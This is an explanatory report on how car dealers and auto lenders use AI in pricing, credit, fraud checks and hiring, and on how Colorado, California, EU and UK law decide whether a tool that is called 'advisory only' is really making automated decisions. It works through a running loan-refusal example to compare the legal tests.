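# Keeping people in charge of credit, loan, pricing and employment decisions when AI assists in car sales and lending

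## How a car and its loan are sold, and where AI enters

Car dealers and auto lenders use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer shoppers' questions, suggest prices, estimate whether a borrower will repay and sort job applications. Some of this work ends in a binding decision, an act that determines a person's legal or financial position, such as refusing credit, setting the interest rate in a contract, accepting a price or rejecting a job applicant. Many firms describe their software as advisory only, meaning that a person weighs its output before making the binding decision and that the software cannot carry out the decision itself. In an automated decision, the system's output determines the result without a person exercising judgment.

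US law generally permits fully automated credit decisions. No general federal rule requires a person to read a loan application, and lenders have relied on statistical credit scores for decades. But the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from considering race, religion, sex and several other characteristics, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guide *What are the different ways to buy or finance a car*. A lender that refuses an applicant must also send an adverse action notice giving its reasons. Colorado, California, the European Union and Britain add duties for certain decisions in which software plays a large part. A firm may therefore keep a person in charge of these decisions because the law requires it, or choose to because it expects fewer mistakes or wants an employee to answer for the result.

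### The steps of a financed purchase

A buyer who needs a loan can get one directly from a bank or credit union, or from a "buy here, pay here" dealer that lends its own money, usually to people with poor credit. A dealer can also arrange an indirect loan with a finance company, which may be a bank, a credit union or a specialist firm. Lawyers on the *Point-of-Sale Finance Series* (2026), a podcast from the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, say indirect loans are more common in the car trade than direct lending.

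A purchase begins with an advertised price, which the dealer sets. The sale price becomes binding when the dealer and buyer sign for it. Dealers use software before they meet the buyer. *AI and AI Governance in Automotive Dealerships*, a white paper from the industry body Standards for Technology in Automotive Retail (STAR), describes tools that adjust a car's price based on its time on the lot, local supply and shopper interest. Lead-scoring tools rank potential customers to show salespeople whom to call first. Chatbots answer questions and book test drives after hours. An error at this stage can carry over into the sale. *From Showroom to Server Room* (2026), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, warns that a chatbot may say a car has a feature it lacks.

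If the buyer has a car to trade in, the dealer appraises it and makes an offer, which the buyer accepts or declines. STAR mentions image-recognition software that finds damage and wear in photographs of vehicles, mainly as help for service technicians. Dealers could also use the software's output in appraisals, and a model that prices a dealer's own stock could estimate the trade-in's market value.

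The salesperson then sends the buyer to the dealership's finance and insurance office, which collects the buyer's details for a credit application. AI tools look for forged documents, compare an identity card with a selfie, and flag signs of identity theft or of "loan stacking", in which someone takes out several loans before the first appears on a credit report. Troutman Pepper Locke observes that these tools catch patterns a human reviewer would miss, but may also flag honest customers more often. Although a fraud warning is not itself a refusal of credit, a dealer who trusts a false one may never send the application to a lender, which ends the sale.

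The dealer also decides where the application goes. Most dealers contact roughly five lenders and then choose one loan to present, according to the CFPB. The buyer does not see this exchange. *Looking under the hood of the auto finance market*, published by the Federal Reserve's Fed Communities, notes that the dealer does not have to present the cheapest offer. STAR describes AI that matches customers with the financing products they are most likely to be approved for. Such a tool can determine which lenders consider a buyer, so some may never see the application even though no one has refused the buyer credit.

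Each finance company that receives the application decides whether it would take the contract and on what terms. This is the credit decision, and it is where underwriting models (statistical models that predict repayment) are mainly used. Credit Acceptance's *Form 10-K*, the 2025 annual filing of a company whose borrowers mostly have low credit scores or none, describes one such system in some detail. Before the dealer receives a response to an electronic application, the company's scoring system combines the credit report, the application, the structure of the proposed deal and data about the vehicle into a single score, which corresponds to an expected collection rate. A formula then calculates how much to pay the dealer, given the expected cash flows and the company's target profit. Every month the company compares the system's projections with what borrowers actually paid.

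Credit Acceptance adds that the decision whether to fund a loan, and for how much, "is made solely by us", meaning the corporation. This places the decision with the finance company rather than the dealer, which matters legally, but the statement would be true whether an employee or the formula made the decision.

In an ordinary indirect loan, the approval comes with a buy rate, the interest rate at which the finance company offers to take the contract from the dealer. The dealer may then raise the rate by adding a dealer markup, up to whatever limit the finance company allows. The dealer typically receives 70 to 75 percent of the markup, according to the Arkansas Attorney General's *Financing Your Vehicle*, and some dealers do not disclose the buy rate. The finance company and the dealer therefore both help set the buyer's interest rate. The finance company may use a model to price the risk,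 while the dealership may use other software to suggest which loan to offer. An employee who reviews the model's output has no control over what the dealership's software suggests.

Buyer and dealer then sign a retail installment contract, under which the buyer pays for the car over time. The dealer is the original creditor but soon assigns the contract to the finance company, which collects the payments. At Credit Acceptance, the dealer generally owns the contract for no "more than a moment". Finance companies are automating this last stage too. Harris reports in *Chase Auto eyes automated booking, AI improvements* that the lender Chase Auto is using AI in 2026 to fully automate the booking and funding of contracts, which is the back-office work between signing the contract and paying the dealer.

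The steps do not always run in this order. Sometimes a dealer lets the buyer drive the car home and later calls to renegotiate the terms. This practice, known as yo-yo financing, regularly leads to lawsuits. Lawyers have also long argued over whether the creditor on paper or the finance company that approves the loan should send the adverse action notice, according to Troutman Pepper Locke.

### How far dealers and finance companies use AI

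Dealers have adopted AI widely, but mostly for tasks removed from the binding decisions. In a May 2026 survey of 483 dealers in Cox Automotive's *AI in Auto Retail Tracker* (2026), 82% used AI in some form, including general chatbots such as ChatGPT and features inside dealership software. Around 40% used it to automate routine tasks, the same share to coordinate follow-up with customers, and 38% to produce written and creative material. Adoption was lower in the finance and insurance office than in sales and marketing. In personnel work, STAR mentions using AI to schedule shifts and screen résumés, and cautions about bias.

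Cox Automotive sells software to dealers and benefits when they buy more of it, but its results are easier to believe because some are unflattering. It found that 69% of dealers expected AI to increase sales and revenue, and 22% had seen it do so. Concern about accuracy tied with cost as the most common barrier, at 45%. Among people planning to buy a vehicle within a year, 63% said they would definitely or probably use AI in the process.

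The best figures for finance companies come from individual firms and mostly concern speed and volume. Chase Auto now decides 80% of applications within minutes, compared with 60% a few years ago, an executive told Harris, who attributes the change to automation. A decision within minutes may involve no person at all, or an analyst who looks at the file briefly. Ally Financial decided a company record of 15.5 million applications in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, leading to $43.7 billion in consumer vehicle financing. That is more than 42,000 applications a day. Spending ten minutes on each would occupy about 1,300 full-time employees, at a company that has roughly 10,000 across all its businesses. The volume has kept up, with 4.6 million applications in the second quarter of 2026, according to Ally Financial's *Q2 2026 Fact Sheet* (2026). These figures don't include how many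 files a person read, but the staff time needed to read every file carefully shows why a finance company might reserve its analysts for doubtful cases.

Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance* describes public unease about AI, based on the organisation's survey of 4,073 US adults in September and October 2025. Three quarters had at least some concern that financial firms' use of AI could produce biased or unfair results, and only 8% thought existing law gives them adequate protection. Respondents' own experience with AI was mostly not positive, except in fraud detection. The questions concerned financial services in general, so the answers are only a rough guide to opinion about car loans.

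### Information, scores, recommendations and actions

The tools used in selling a car and its loan produce four kinds of output, which leave different amounts of work to a person. Information describes something, as when a chatbot lists a car's features or software summarises a credit report. A score places a person or a car on a scale, as with a lead score or an estimated probability of default. A recommendation is a proposed choice, such as refusing an application or cutting a car's price by $500. An action changes something outside the software, as when the new price appears on the website or the refusal reaches the dealer.

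An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions in other software by itself. STAR gives the hypothetical example of an agent that identifies a slow day ahead in the service department, selects customers whose cars are due for maintenance, writes to them and books the appointments. In its white paper, STAR says agents are only starting to appear in car retail, in pilot programs. It advises dealers to insist on software that lets them limit what an agent can do, and suggests requiring human confirmation before an agent finalises a large order.

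One kind of output can easily turn into another. A score becomes a recommendation once a firm sets a cut-off. The recommendation becomes an action if the software transmits it unless someone steps in, and the firm may have made that change in a settings menu without changing the model.

A hypothetical buyer wants to borrow $30,000 over 72 months. The amount is close to average. Americans took out 2.2 million vehicle loans worth $69.9 billion in December 2025, an average of nearly $31,800, according to the CFPB's *Auto loans* data. The finance company's model puts the buyer's risk of default at 14%, meaning that about 14 of 100 similar borrowers are predicted to fail to repay. The company's cut-off is 12%, so the software recommends refusal. Refusal would not be unusual, since the approval rate for vehicle loans was 70.9% in February 2026, according to Cox Automotive's *Dealertrack Credit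 Availability Index* (2026). A credit analyst at the company may override the recommendation. If the company approves the loan, the buy rate is 7% and the dealer may add up to two percentage points, for a contract rate between 7% and 9%.

Whether the software in this example is advisory depends on what happens after the 14% appears. If the system sends the refusal to the dealer at once, and the analyst opens the file only if the dealer calls to object, the refusal is automated in the ordinary sense, even though the analyst can reverse it. If the system holds every recommended refusal until the analyst has read the application and entered a decision, a person decides, even though the model, score and cut-off are the same. In an intermediate arrangement, the analyst must release each refusal with a click but has only a few seconds and no information beyond the score. The analyst then makes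 the decision in form, but perhaps not in substance.

For this reason, "advisory only" is a claim about the whole process, and no one can verify it by inspecting the software alone. Whether it is true depends on what the system does when nobody responds, who can stop it, and what the reviewer sees and has time to consider. The claim also has to cover every tool that affects the outcome. When Ally Financial (2025) gave its whole workforce access to Ally.ai, an in-house system for tasks such as drafting emails and summarising calls, its technology chief spoke of "keeping the human factor at the center of every decision". That is a believable description of a drafting aid whose user reads the draft before sending it, but it did not describe how the company underwrites vehicle loans.

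People other than the analyst also make decisions that affect the $30,000 application. Someone at the finance company chose the 12% cut-off, which determines how the software sorts thousands of applicants whom that person will never meet. If the loan is approved, someone at the dealership will choose the markup. An analyst who studies the file and overrides the refusal makes a real decision about whether this buyer gets credit, but doesn't decide whether the buyer pays 7% or 9% for it.

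## When a tool only advises: the Colorado and California tests

From 1 January 2027, a firm in Colorado or California that describes its software as advisory may have to meet a legal test. Colorado's law can cover a tool even when a person makes the decision, if the tool's output helped shape the result. California's rules apply only where software replaces human judgment, and they define how much a person must do to prevent that. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls the two thresholds "vastly different". The difference is greater still for vehicle loans, because California exempts most of the data in a loan application and Colorado does not.

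### Colorado's four questions

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, replaced a 2024 law that had never taken effect. It applies to anyone doing business in Colorado who uses a covered tool, regardless of size, from a family-owned dealership to a national bank. The law covers a tool only if the answer to each of four questions is "yes".

The tool must first count as automated decision-making technology (ADMT). Colorado defines ADMT as technology that processes personal data and computes an output "used to make, guide, or assist a decision" about an individual. The output may be a prediction, score, ranking, recommendation or other information. This broad definition covers a finance company's default model and software that ranks résumés. It probably does not cover a program that prices a used car from its age, mileage and local supply,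 because the program processes no personal data and its output concerns a vehicle. The program might count if it adjusted the price using what the dealer knew about a particular shopper.

The decision must also be consequential, which broadly means that it affects a person's access to one of seven kinds of opportunity or service. The list includes employment and "a financial or lending service" but not buying a vehicle, so setting a car's cash price is not a consequential decision. The attorney general's August 2026 draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, defined a financial or lending service to include extending credit and providing installment payment plans, which covers both a bank's car loan and a dealer's retail installment contract. Refusing credit is therefore consequential, and a difference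 in price or terms also counts if it is likely to materially limit someone's access to credit.

The remaining two questions test for what the Act calls material influence. The output must be a more than trivial ("non-de minimis") factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome. The Act lists several ways of affecting an outcome, including constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending and classifying. It excludes "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses".

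These two conditions usually go together, but not always. If an analyst learns from an employer that an applicant's job has ended, decides to refuse the loan, and only then glances at the model's estimate, the estimate played no part in the decision. If the analyst was undecided and the estimate settled the matter, it was a real factor and changed the result. The hard case is an analyst who gives the estimate some weight but would have refused without it. The estimate was then more than trivial in the analyst's reasoning but didn't change the outcome. The statute doesn't clearly resolve this case, because it treats scoring and recommending as ways of affecting an outcome in themselves. Much of the argument over the attorney general's rules concerns this case.

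A firm must tell people about a covered tool before using it, and a prominent public notice is enough. It must give further notices to people it refuses and, where commercially reasonable, offer them human review.

### What the Act leaves out

Colorado's definition of ADMT excludes calculators, databases and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. It also excludes tools used only to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for a person to review. Software that only condenses a 20-page credit file for an analyst to review therefore falls outside the Act.

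The exclusion no longer applies once a summary includes a judgement. A parallel provision on consequential decisions protects summarising only if the system produces no score, recommendation, prediction "or other inference" that materially influences the outcome. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed to define such an inference as any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" by the tool. On this reading, a summary stating that the applicant paid late twice in 2025 would stay outside the Act, but one describing the applicant as an unreliable payer would not.

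A separate exclusion covers a chatbot if nobody contracts for, advertises, markets, configures or intends it for use in a consequential decision, and if an acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in one. A dealership's website assistant that answers questions about fuel economy can meet both conditions, but one that tells shoppers whether they qualify for a loan probably cannot. An acceptable use policy does not protect a finance manager who pastes an application into a general chatbot and asks whether to approve it, because the manager then intends to use the chatbot in a consequential decision.

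The Act also excludes advertising and marketing, which should cover most lead scoring in car sales, and activities relating to fraud prevention, including identity verification. A buyer who loses a sale because of a false fraud warning would therefore probably have no rights under this Act.

Software that chooses which lenders receive an application is harder to classify. The dealer could describe it as "administrative routing", but the Act excludes routing only if it does not materially influence access to the service. A tool that withholds an application from the one lender willing to approve it influences access. The dealer could also describe the choice as a "differentiated product recommendation", which the Act excludes without that condition, so whether the Act covers the software could depend on whether that label applies.

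### The attorney general's rules

The Act allows the attorney general to clarify material influence through presumptions, examples and objective indicators. In the August notice, the Department of Law proposed two alternatives, Standard 1 and Standard 2, which differ in what they count as a trivial factor.

Standard 1 would have limited the word to a factor with a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact" on the outcome. An output would not become trivial merely because other factors mattered more, so a lender's model that contributed a fifth of the weight in a decision would still count. The relevant evidence included whether the decision-maker saw the output before deciding, whether they also saw the primary evidence, and whether their judgment was independent.

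Under Standard 2, a factor is trivial if it is not a "substantial factor". An output may be trivial if independent information played a significantly larger role, so the model with a fifth of the weight might fall outside the law. Most of the evidence concerns whether the reviewer analysed other information, understood the subject and had the authority to decide differently.

Under both versions, the department would presume material influence if the tool produced a score, recommendation or similar output about the individual, the decision-maker reviewed that output or received information the tool had screened, and the decision was consistent with the output. The firm could then produce evidence to the contrary.

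Under Standard 1, a firm could show that the decision-maker recorded a judgment before the tool's output was available, never looked at the output, or decided against it. The firm could also show that another documented and consistently applied factor, such as a minimum grade average, determined the decision. Under Standard 2, the firm could show that someone with the necessary authority and knowledge independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome, even if that person saw the output first. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's privacy blog, concluded that Standard 2 would be easier to satisfy given how firms work today.

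The department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft of 6 October, according to Crenshaw (2026), who wrote to the attorney general on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a national business federation. That draft also recognised consistently applied hard cut-offs as grounds for rebuttal. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups from banking, technology and other industries objected at the public hearing on 26 October to the short compliance period and possible conflicts with existing law.

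The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes parts of the adopted text. The rules presume material influence if a tool produces a score, ranking, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". To rebut the presumption, a firm can show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and had the authority, the expertise and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. Neither of the August standards mentioned time, and the time requirement may be the most demanding addition for a lender with a long queue of applications.

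The adopted rules include a hiring example that is easy to adapt to credit decisions. In it, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. If the manager hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut it.

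Staney cautions that the adopted rules were not yet final in early December. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over Colorado's 2024 law, and that the state has suspended enforcement of the law that replaced it. Staney describes a court order that delays enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

The law therefore takes effect on 1 January with no immediate prospect of enforcement. But the Act applies to decisions made from that date and requires firms to keep compliance records for at least three years. A lender that waits for the ruling before keeping records can't later document what its analysts read for earlier decisions.

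### The dispute over the presumption

Crenshaw objects that the presumption in the October draft treats correlation as causation. It applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool, so in Crenshaw's words it "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". The Chamber also fears that firms will see less reason for human review if the law gives them no credit for it.

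The statistical part of this objection is sound for a single decision. If a careless analyst accepts every recommendation and a careful one, working with a good model, agrees with 90% of them, one agreement is almost no evidence of which analyst made the decision, because the careless analyst is only 1.1 times as likely to agree. A hundred agreements in a row are strong evidence that the analyst is the careless one, since the careful analyst would produce such a run only about once in 38,000 times if each agreement were independent. The presumption applies to each decision separately, which is where agreement is least informative.

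But a presumption also determines who must produce the evidence, and on that point the attorney general's argument is stronger. The finance company has the logs showing which documents the analyst opened and for how long, and the applicant has no such evidence. A careful reviewer whose employer keeps those logs can rebut the presumption. The remaining burden is keeping a usable record for every file, including the many easy ones.

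The Chamber proposed removing the condition that the decision be consistent with the output, and relying on the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent work. Removing the condition alone would have widened the presumption, because reviewers who disagreed with the tool would also trigger it. The adopted wording that Staney quotes appears to do something similar. Under that wording, the presumption depends on whether the decision-maker saw the output. A decision that departs from the output is listed as evidence to rebut the presumption, so a reviewer who agrees with the tool still has more to prove than one who overrides it.

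The American Financial Services Association (AFSA), which represents vehicle lenders, wanted fixed credit cut-offs to count as rebutting the presumption. This makes sense when the cut-off applies to a plain fact such as income. If a lender has a written rule refusing every applicant who earns less than $2,000 a month and never departs from it, a default estimate on the same screen makes no difference to an applicant who earns $1,700.

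The argument does not work for a cut-off on the model's own estimate, such as the 12% cut-off in the running example, because without the estimate there would be nothing to compare with the cut-off. Standard 1 reflected this distinction by allowing rebuttal by "other" dispositive factors, meaning factors apart from the tool's output.

A cut-off on a credit score bought from an outside company falls in between. The score is a computed prediction about a person, so it seems to be an ADMT output itself. But the August draft gave a credit score of 580 as an example of personal data that a tool used and that led to automatic denial. Staney's list of the adopted rebuttal evidence does not mention cut-offs, so a lender should check the final text before relying on one.

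Crenshaw went further and asked the department to exclude tools that apply fixed "if-then" rules, on the ground that they exercise no discretion. That is true, but it also means that no one has used any discretion about the applicant. An example in the August draft conflicts with the Chamber's request. In it, a tool finds that a homebuyer's income is above the limit for a grant, an employee reviews the result, and the organisation still owes the homebuyer a disclosure. Fixed rules do have an advantage over complex models, because a lender can state the reason for refusal exactly, but that doesn't justify letting the lender leave the tool unmentioned.

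In an earlier letter, *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the department to exclude underwriting and risk-based pricing that federal law already regulates. That request is hard to reconcile with the statute, which names lending as a covered area and has a separate provision on how creditors can combine Colorado's notices with the federal ones. The legislature would have had little reason to write that provision if it meant to exclude federally regulated lenders.

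SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, made a narrower request that the rules recognise that "automated out-sorting for human review" does not materially influence a decision. For example, a finance company might automatically approve applicants below 8% risk and send those between 8% and 12% to an analyst. Sending an application to an analyst does not refuse it, so SIFMA is right about the referral alone. But if the analyst can also see the 11% risk score that prompted the referral, the score becomes part of the decision in the usual way.

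The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in calling for stronger rules. The statute's wording gives their side a good argument against Standard 2. The 2024 law used the phrase "substantial factor", which the legislature replaced with "non-de minimis factor". Standard 2 brings the old phrase back by defining a de minimis factor as one that is not substantial. In ordinary English, a factor can be neither trivial nor substantial, and a model with a fifth of the weight in a decision is probably an example.

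But if a stricter rule imposed every duty as soon as an analyst looked at the score, however thorough the review that followed, lenders would have one less reason to pay for the analyst's time. Standard 2 at least reduces a lender's duties in return for a real review.

### California's test of human involvement

California's ADMT rules are regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law. They apply to significant decisions, meaning decisions that provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The rules define ADMT as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement.

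Human involvement has a three-part definition, and the reviewer must satisfy all of it:

- The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- The reviewer analyses the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

In California, an analyst can give a score great weight and follow it nearly every time without bringing the software under the rules, as long as the analyst understood the score, examined the rest of the file and could have decided otherwise. Under Colorado's statute, the same score would be more than a trivial factor, and the firm would have to rely on the rebuttal evidence.

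CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complained that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's. It asked Colorado to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the Act wherever "a human retains full decision authority". That test would have been looser than California's, which requires more than authority. In California, an analyst who can overrule the software but never opens the file does not count as human involvement.

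CCIA had a better point about forecasts that aren't about any particular person. It worried that the Act's word "constraining" might cover, for example, a system that predicts a shift will need 40 workers but doesn't choose them. The August presumption largely met this concern, since it applied only to output about the individual whose case was being decided. The presumption should pose little risk to a dealership that uses software to forecast how many salespeople it needs on a Saturday.

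Colorado moved closer to California by choosing Standard 2. Both states now look for a reviewer with knowledge, authority and information beyond the score. Colorado still presumes that the tool influenced the decision unless the firm shows otherwise, and it now also considers the time available for review. California's definition has no such presumption and sets no minimum time, but a reviewer could hardly "analyse" a loan file in a few seconds.

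### Which firms and loans California's rules reach

California's privacy law covers a for-profit company doing business in the state if it meets any one of three thresholds: having annual gross revenue above $26.625 million; buying, selling or sharing the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households; or earning at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. The state adjusts the revenue threshold for inflation every two years. At $30,000 a vehicle, that threshold is about 890 sales a year, or 17 a week, so a busy new-car dealership would exceed it but a small used-car lot would not.

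A large lender passes it easily, but most of its loan decisions are then exempt. California's privacy law does not apply to personal information that a company collects or processes subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on the privacy of consumers' financial information. The exemption applies to the data rather than the company, so a bank can be exempt for its loan files and covered for its job applications.

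Federal law treats both the lender and a dealer that arranges financing as financial institutions. Gramm-Leach-Bliley covers the information a buyer gives on an application for a personal car loan and the credit report the lender obtains to decide on it. These are the main inputs to an underwriting model. California's ADMT rules therefore probably do not cover an ordinary car-loan refusal, even if no person saw the application and even though the rules name lending as a significant decision.

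California's rules still apply to some decisions outside the Gramm-Leach-Bliley exemption. Gramm-Leach-Bliley protects people who seek financial products for personal, family or household purposes, so California's rules may cover a self-employed plumber who finances a van for work. The exemption may also not cover information that a dealer gathers from website visitors who never ask for credit, but dealers seldom use that information to make a significant decision. Employees and job applicants are the largest remaining group, so for most California dealerships the human-involvement test will matter chiefly when they use software to screen résumés or set pay.

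Colorado's Gramm-Leach-Bliley clause is much narrower. A firm need not disclose nonpublic personal information if doing so would violate the federal Act, but the state law still covers the data and the decision. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that Colorado's law applies to various data sets that California's ADMT rules exempt, and predicts that Colorado's rules will therefore influence AI policy more widely.

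### The running example under both tests

In the running example, the software recommends refusing a 72-month loan of $30,000 because of the model's 14% estimate. Suppose an analyst must confirm the recommendation before it takes effect.

One analyst sees the estimate, clicks to confirm and moves on after 40 seconds. In Colorado the model is ADMT, the refusal is consequential, and the presumption applies because the analyst saw the output. The finance company would need evidence that the analyst independently reviewed substantial information over a reasonable time. Forty seconds might be enough to notice that a required document is missing, but not to read a credit report, check the buyer's income and consider whether the model has overlooked something. The refusal therefore comes under the Act, even though the analyst had authority to override the model. California's test would give the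 same result if the data were not exempt, because the analyst examined nothing but the output.

Another analyst reviews the file with the estimate hidden. At 9%, the highest contract rate in the example, the loan would cost $541 a month. The buyer earns $3,200 a month before tax and already pays $1,400 in rent and $600 on other debts. With the loan, these payments would total $2,541, or 79% of income. The analyst records a refusal for that reason and only then opens the estimate. This process would have satisfied even Standard 1, and the company can probably rebut the presumption under the adopted rules. California's rules would not apply either, because a person made the decision without relying on the output.

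Many careful analysts will see the 14% first, spend 15 minutes on the file and then agree with the recommendation. The Colorado and California tests differ most in this intermediate case.

| What the analyst does before refusing | Colorado: Standard 1, proposed in August | Colorado: adopted rules | California, if the data were not exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the estimate and confirms in 40 seconds | Covered | Covered | Covered |
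| Sees the estimate, then studies the file for 15 minutes | Probably covered | Probably not covered, if the company has records | Not covered |
| Studies the file and records a decision, then sees the estimate | Not covered | Probably not covered, if the company has records | Not covered |

The same model can therefore be covered for one refusal and not for the next, depending on who handled the file. But Colorado requires a finance company to give notice before it uses a covered tool, when nobody yet knows how carefully the analyst will work. The simplest course is to post the notice for every applicant. A company whose software automatically approves low-risk applications has to do this anyway, because those approvals are also consequential decisions. For such a company, proving that analysts reviewed refusals carefully would remove only the duties that follow a refusal.

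## When a tool only advises: the European and British tests

European law restricts automated decisions directly, whereas Colorado and California mainly attach duties to them. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a firm may let software alone make an important decision about someone in only three situations. The restriction does not apply if a person plays a real part in the decision, so European lenders have had a reason to call their tools advisory since the GDPR took effect in 2018. That description now protects them less, because the EU's highest court has ruled that producing a credit score can itself be the decision, and newer EU laws on consumer credit and AI apply even when a person decides. Britain has instead loosened its rules, and since February 2026 has allowed most automated decisions as long as the firm provides safeguards.

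### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention, so a refused car loan and a rejected job application qualify. A used car's advertised price generally does not, because it is the same for every shopper and is not a decision about a person.

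In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the article as a prohibition, although it is worded as a right. A lender can therefore break the rule even if no applicant objects.

Human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is more than a formality. The EU data protection authorities' guidelines, revised in 2018, call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. An employee who routinely passes on the software's result does not count. This standard is close to California's definition of human involvement.

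The three exceptions allow a fully automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

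Consent is a weak basis for most lenders. The GDPR requires people to give it freely, and a lender that turns away all applicants who withhold it will struggle to show that applicants had a choice. The contract exception suits lenders better, but lenders and privacy campaigners disagree about when automation is "necessary".

### When the score is the decision

The 2023 judgment concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only sent information to its customers, who made the actual decisions.

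The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already an automated decision. The judges considered three conditions. They read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. The parties agreed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. On the third condition, the effect on OQ, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The CJEU concluded that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which the lender "draws strongly".

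The judges also wanted to close a gap. If the lender alone made a decision, OQ could not use her right to information about automated decisions against SCHUFA. The lender could not help her either, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

The legal position of a company that sells scores depends on how its customers use them. Suppose two lenders buy the same score and each receives 100 applications below the recommended minimum. One refuses 98 of them without looking further. The other has analysts examine income, deposit and existing debts, and refuses 60. The supplier is probably making automated decisions about the first lender's applicants but not the second's, although it ran identical software for both. The supplier cannot detect this difference by examining its own product. If it wants to rely on its customers' judgment, it therefore needs contracts that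 require them to exercise it, and figures on how often they override the score.

The CJEU's test is how strongly the lender relies on the score. The refusal rate was evidence of that, but a high rate is not conclusive, because a careful analyst may also agree with the score most of the time. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out that the ruling depends on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. A supplier in another case could dispute that description with its own evidence.

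A supplier that does make automated decisions needs one of the three exceptions, and none fits well. The supplier usually has no contract with the applicant, although it could argue that the lender's contract is enough. German law has a provision on credit scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it authorised SCHUFA's work, because it regulates how scores are used, not how they are produced. The CJEU added that a national law cannot authorise scoring that breaks the GDPR's other principles.

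The judgment is less clear about a finance company that builds its own model, as in the running example. The gap that worried the judges does not arise in that case, because the company knows how its model works and can explain it. If an analyst merely confirms the estimate, Article 22 covers the refusal anyway. If the analyst examines the file but gives the estimate great weight, the broad definition of "decision" might still cover the estimate itself. It probably does not, since the judges extended the rule to stop firms from avoiding it by dividing the work between them.

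### The explanation a lender owes

An applicant who faces an automated decision has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. An operator refused CK the contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent suggested that her credit was good, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

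An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated with the same rule over a twelve-month period. The CJEU took a different approach, holding that although people have a genuine right to an explanation, neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough to be one. However complex its model, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

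The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. In the running example, the finance company might write that the model estimated a 14% risk of default against a limit of 12%, and that the estimate would have been 11% if the buyer had been paying $350 a month on other debts instead of $600. The buyer could then check the $600 figure and dispute it if it was wrong. The company would have to run the model again to produce this, and one example would not show everything that counted against the buyer, but it would be more useful than a list of weights.

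A supplier can still protect trade secrets, but it must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains. Under these two judgments, SCHUFA could no longer refuse an applicant's request for information by citing secrecy and saying that the lender makes the decision.

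### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would have rewritten Article 22 to state when automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to face them. It would also have let a firm use the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

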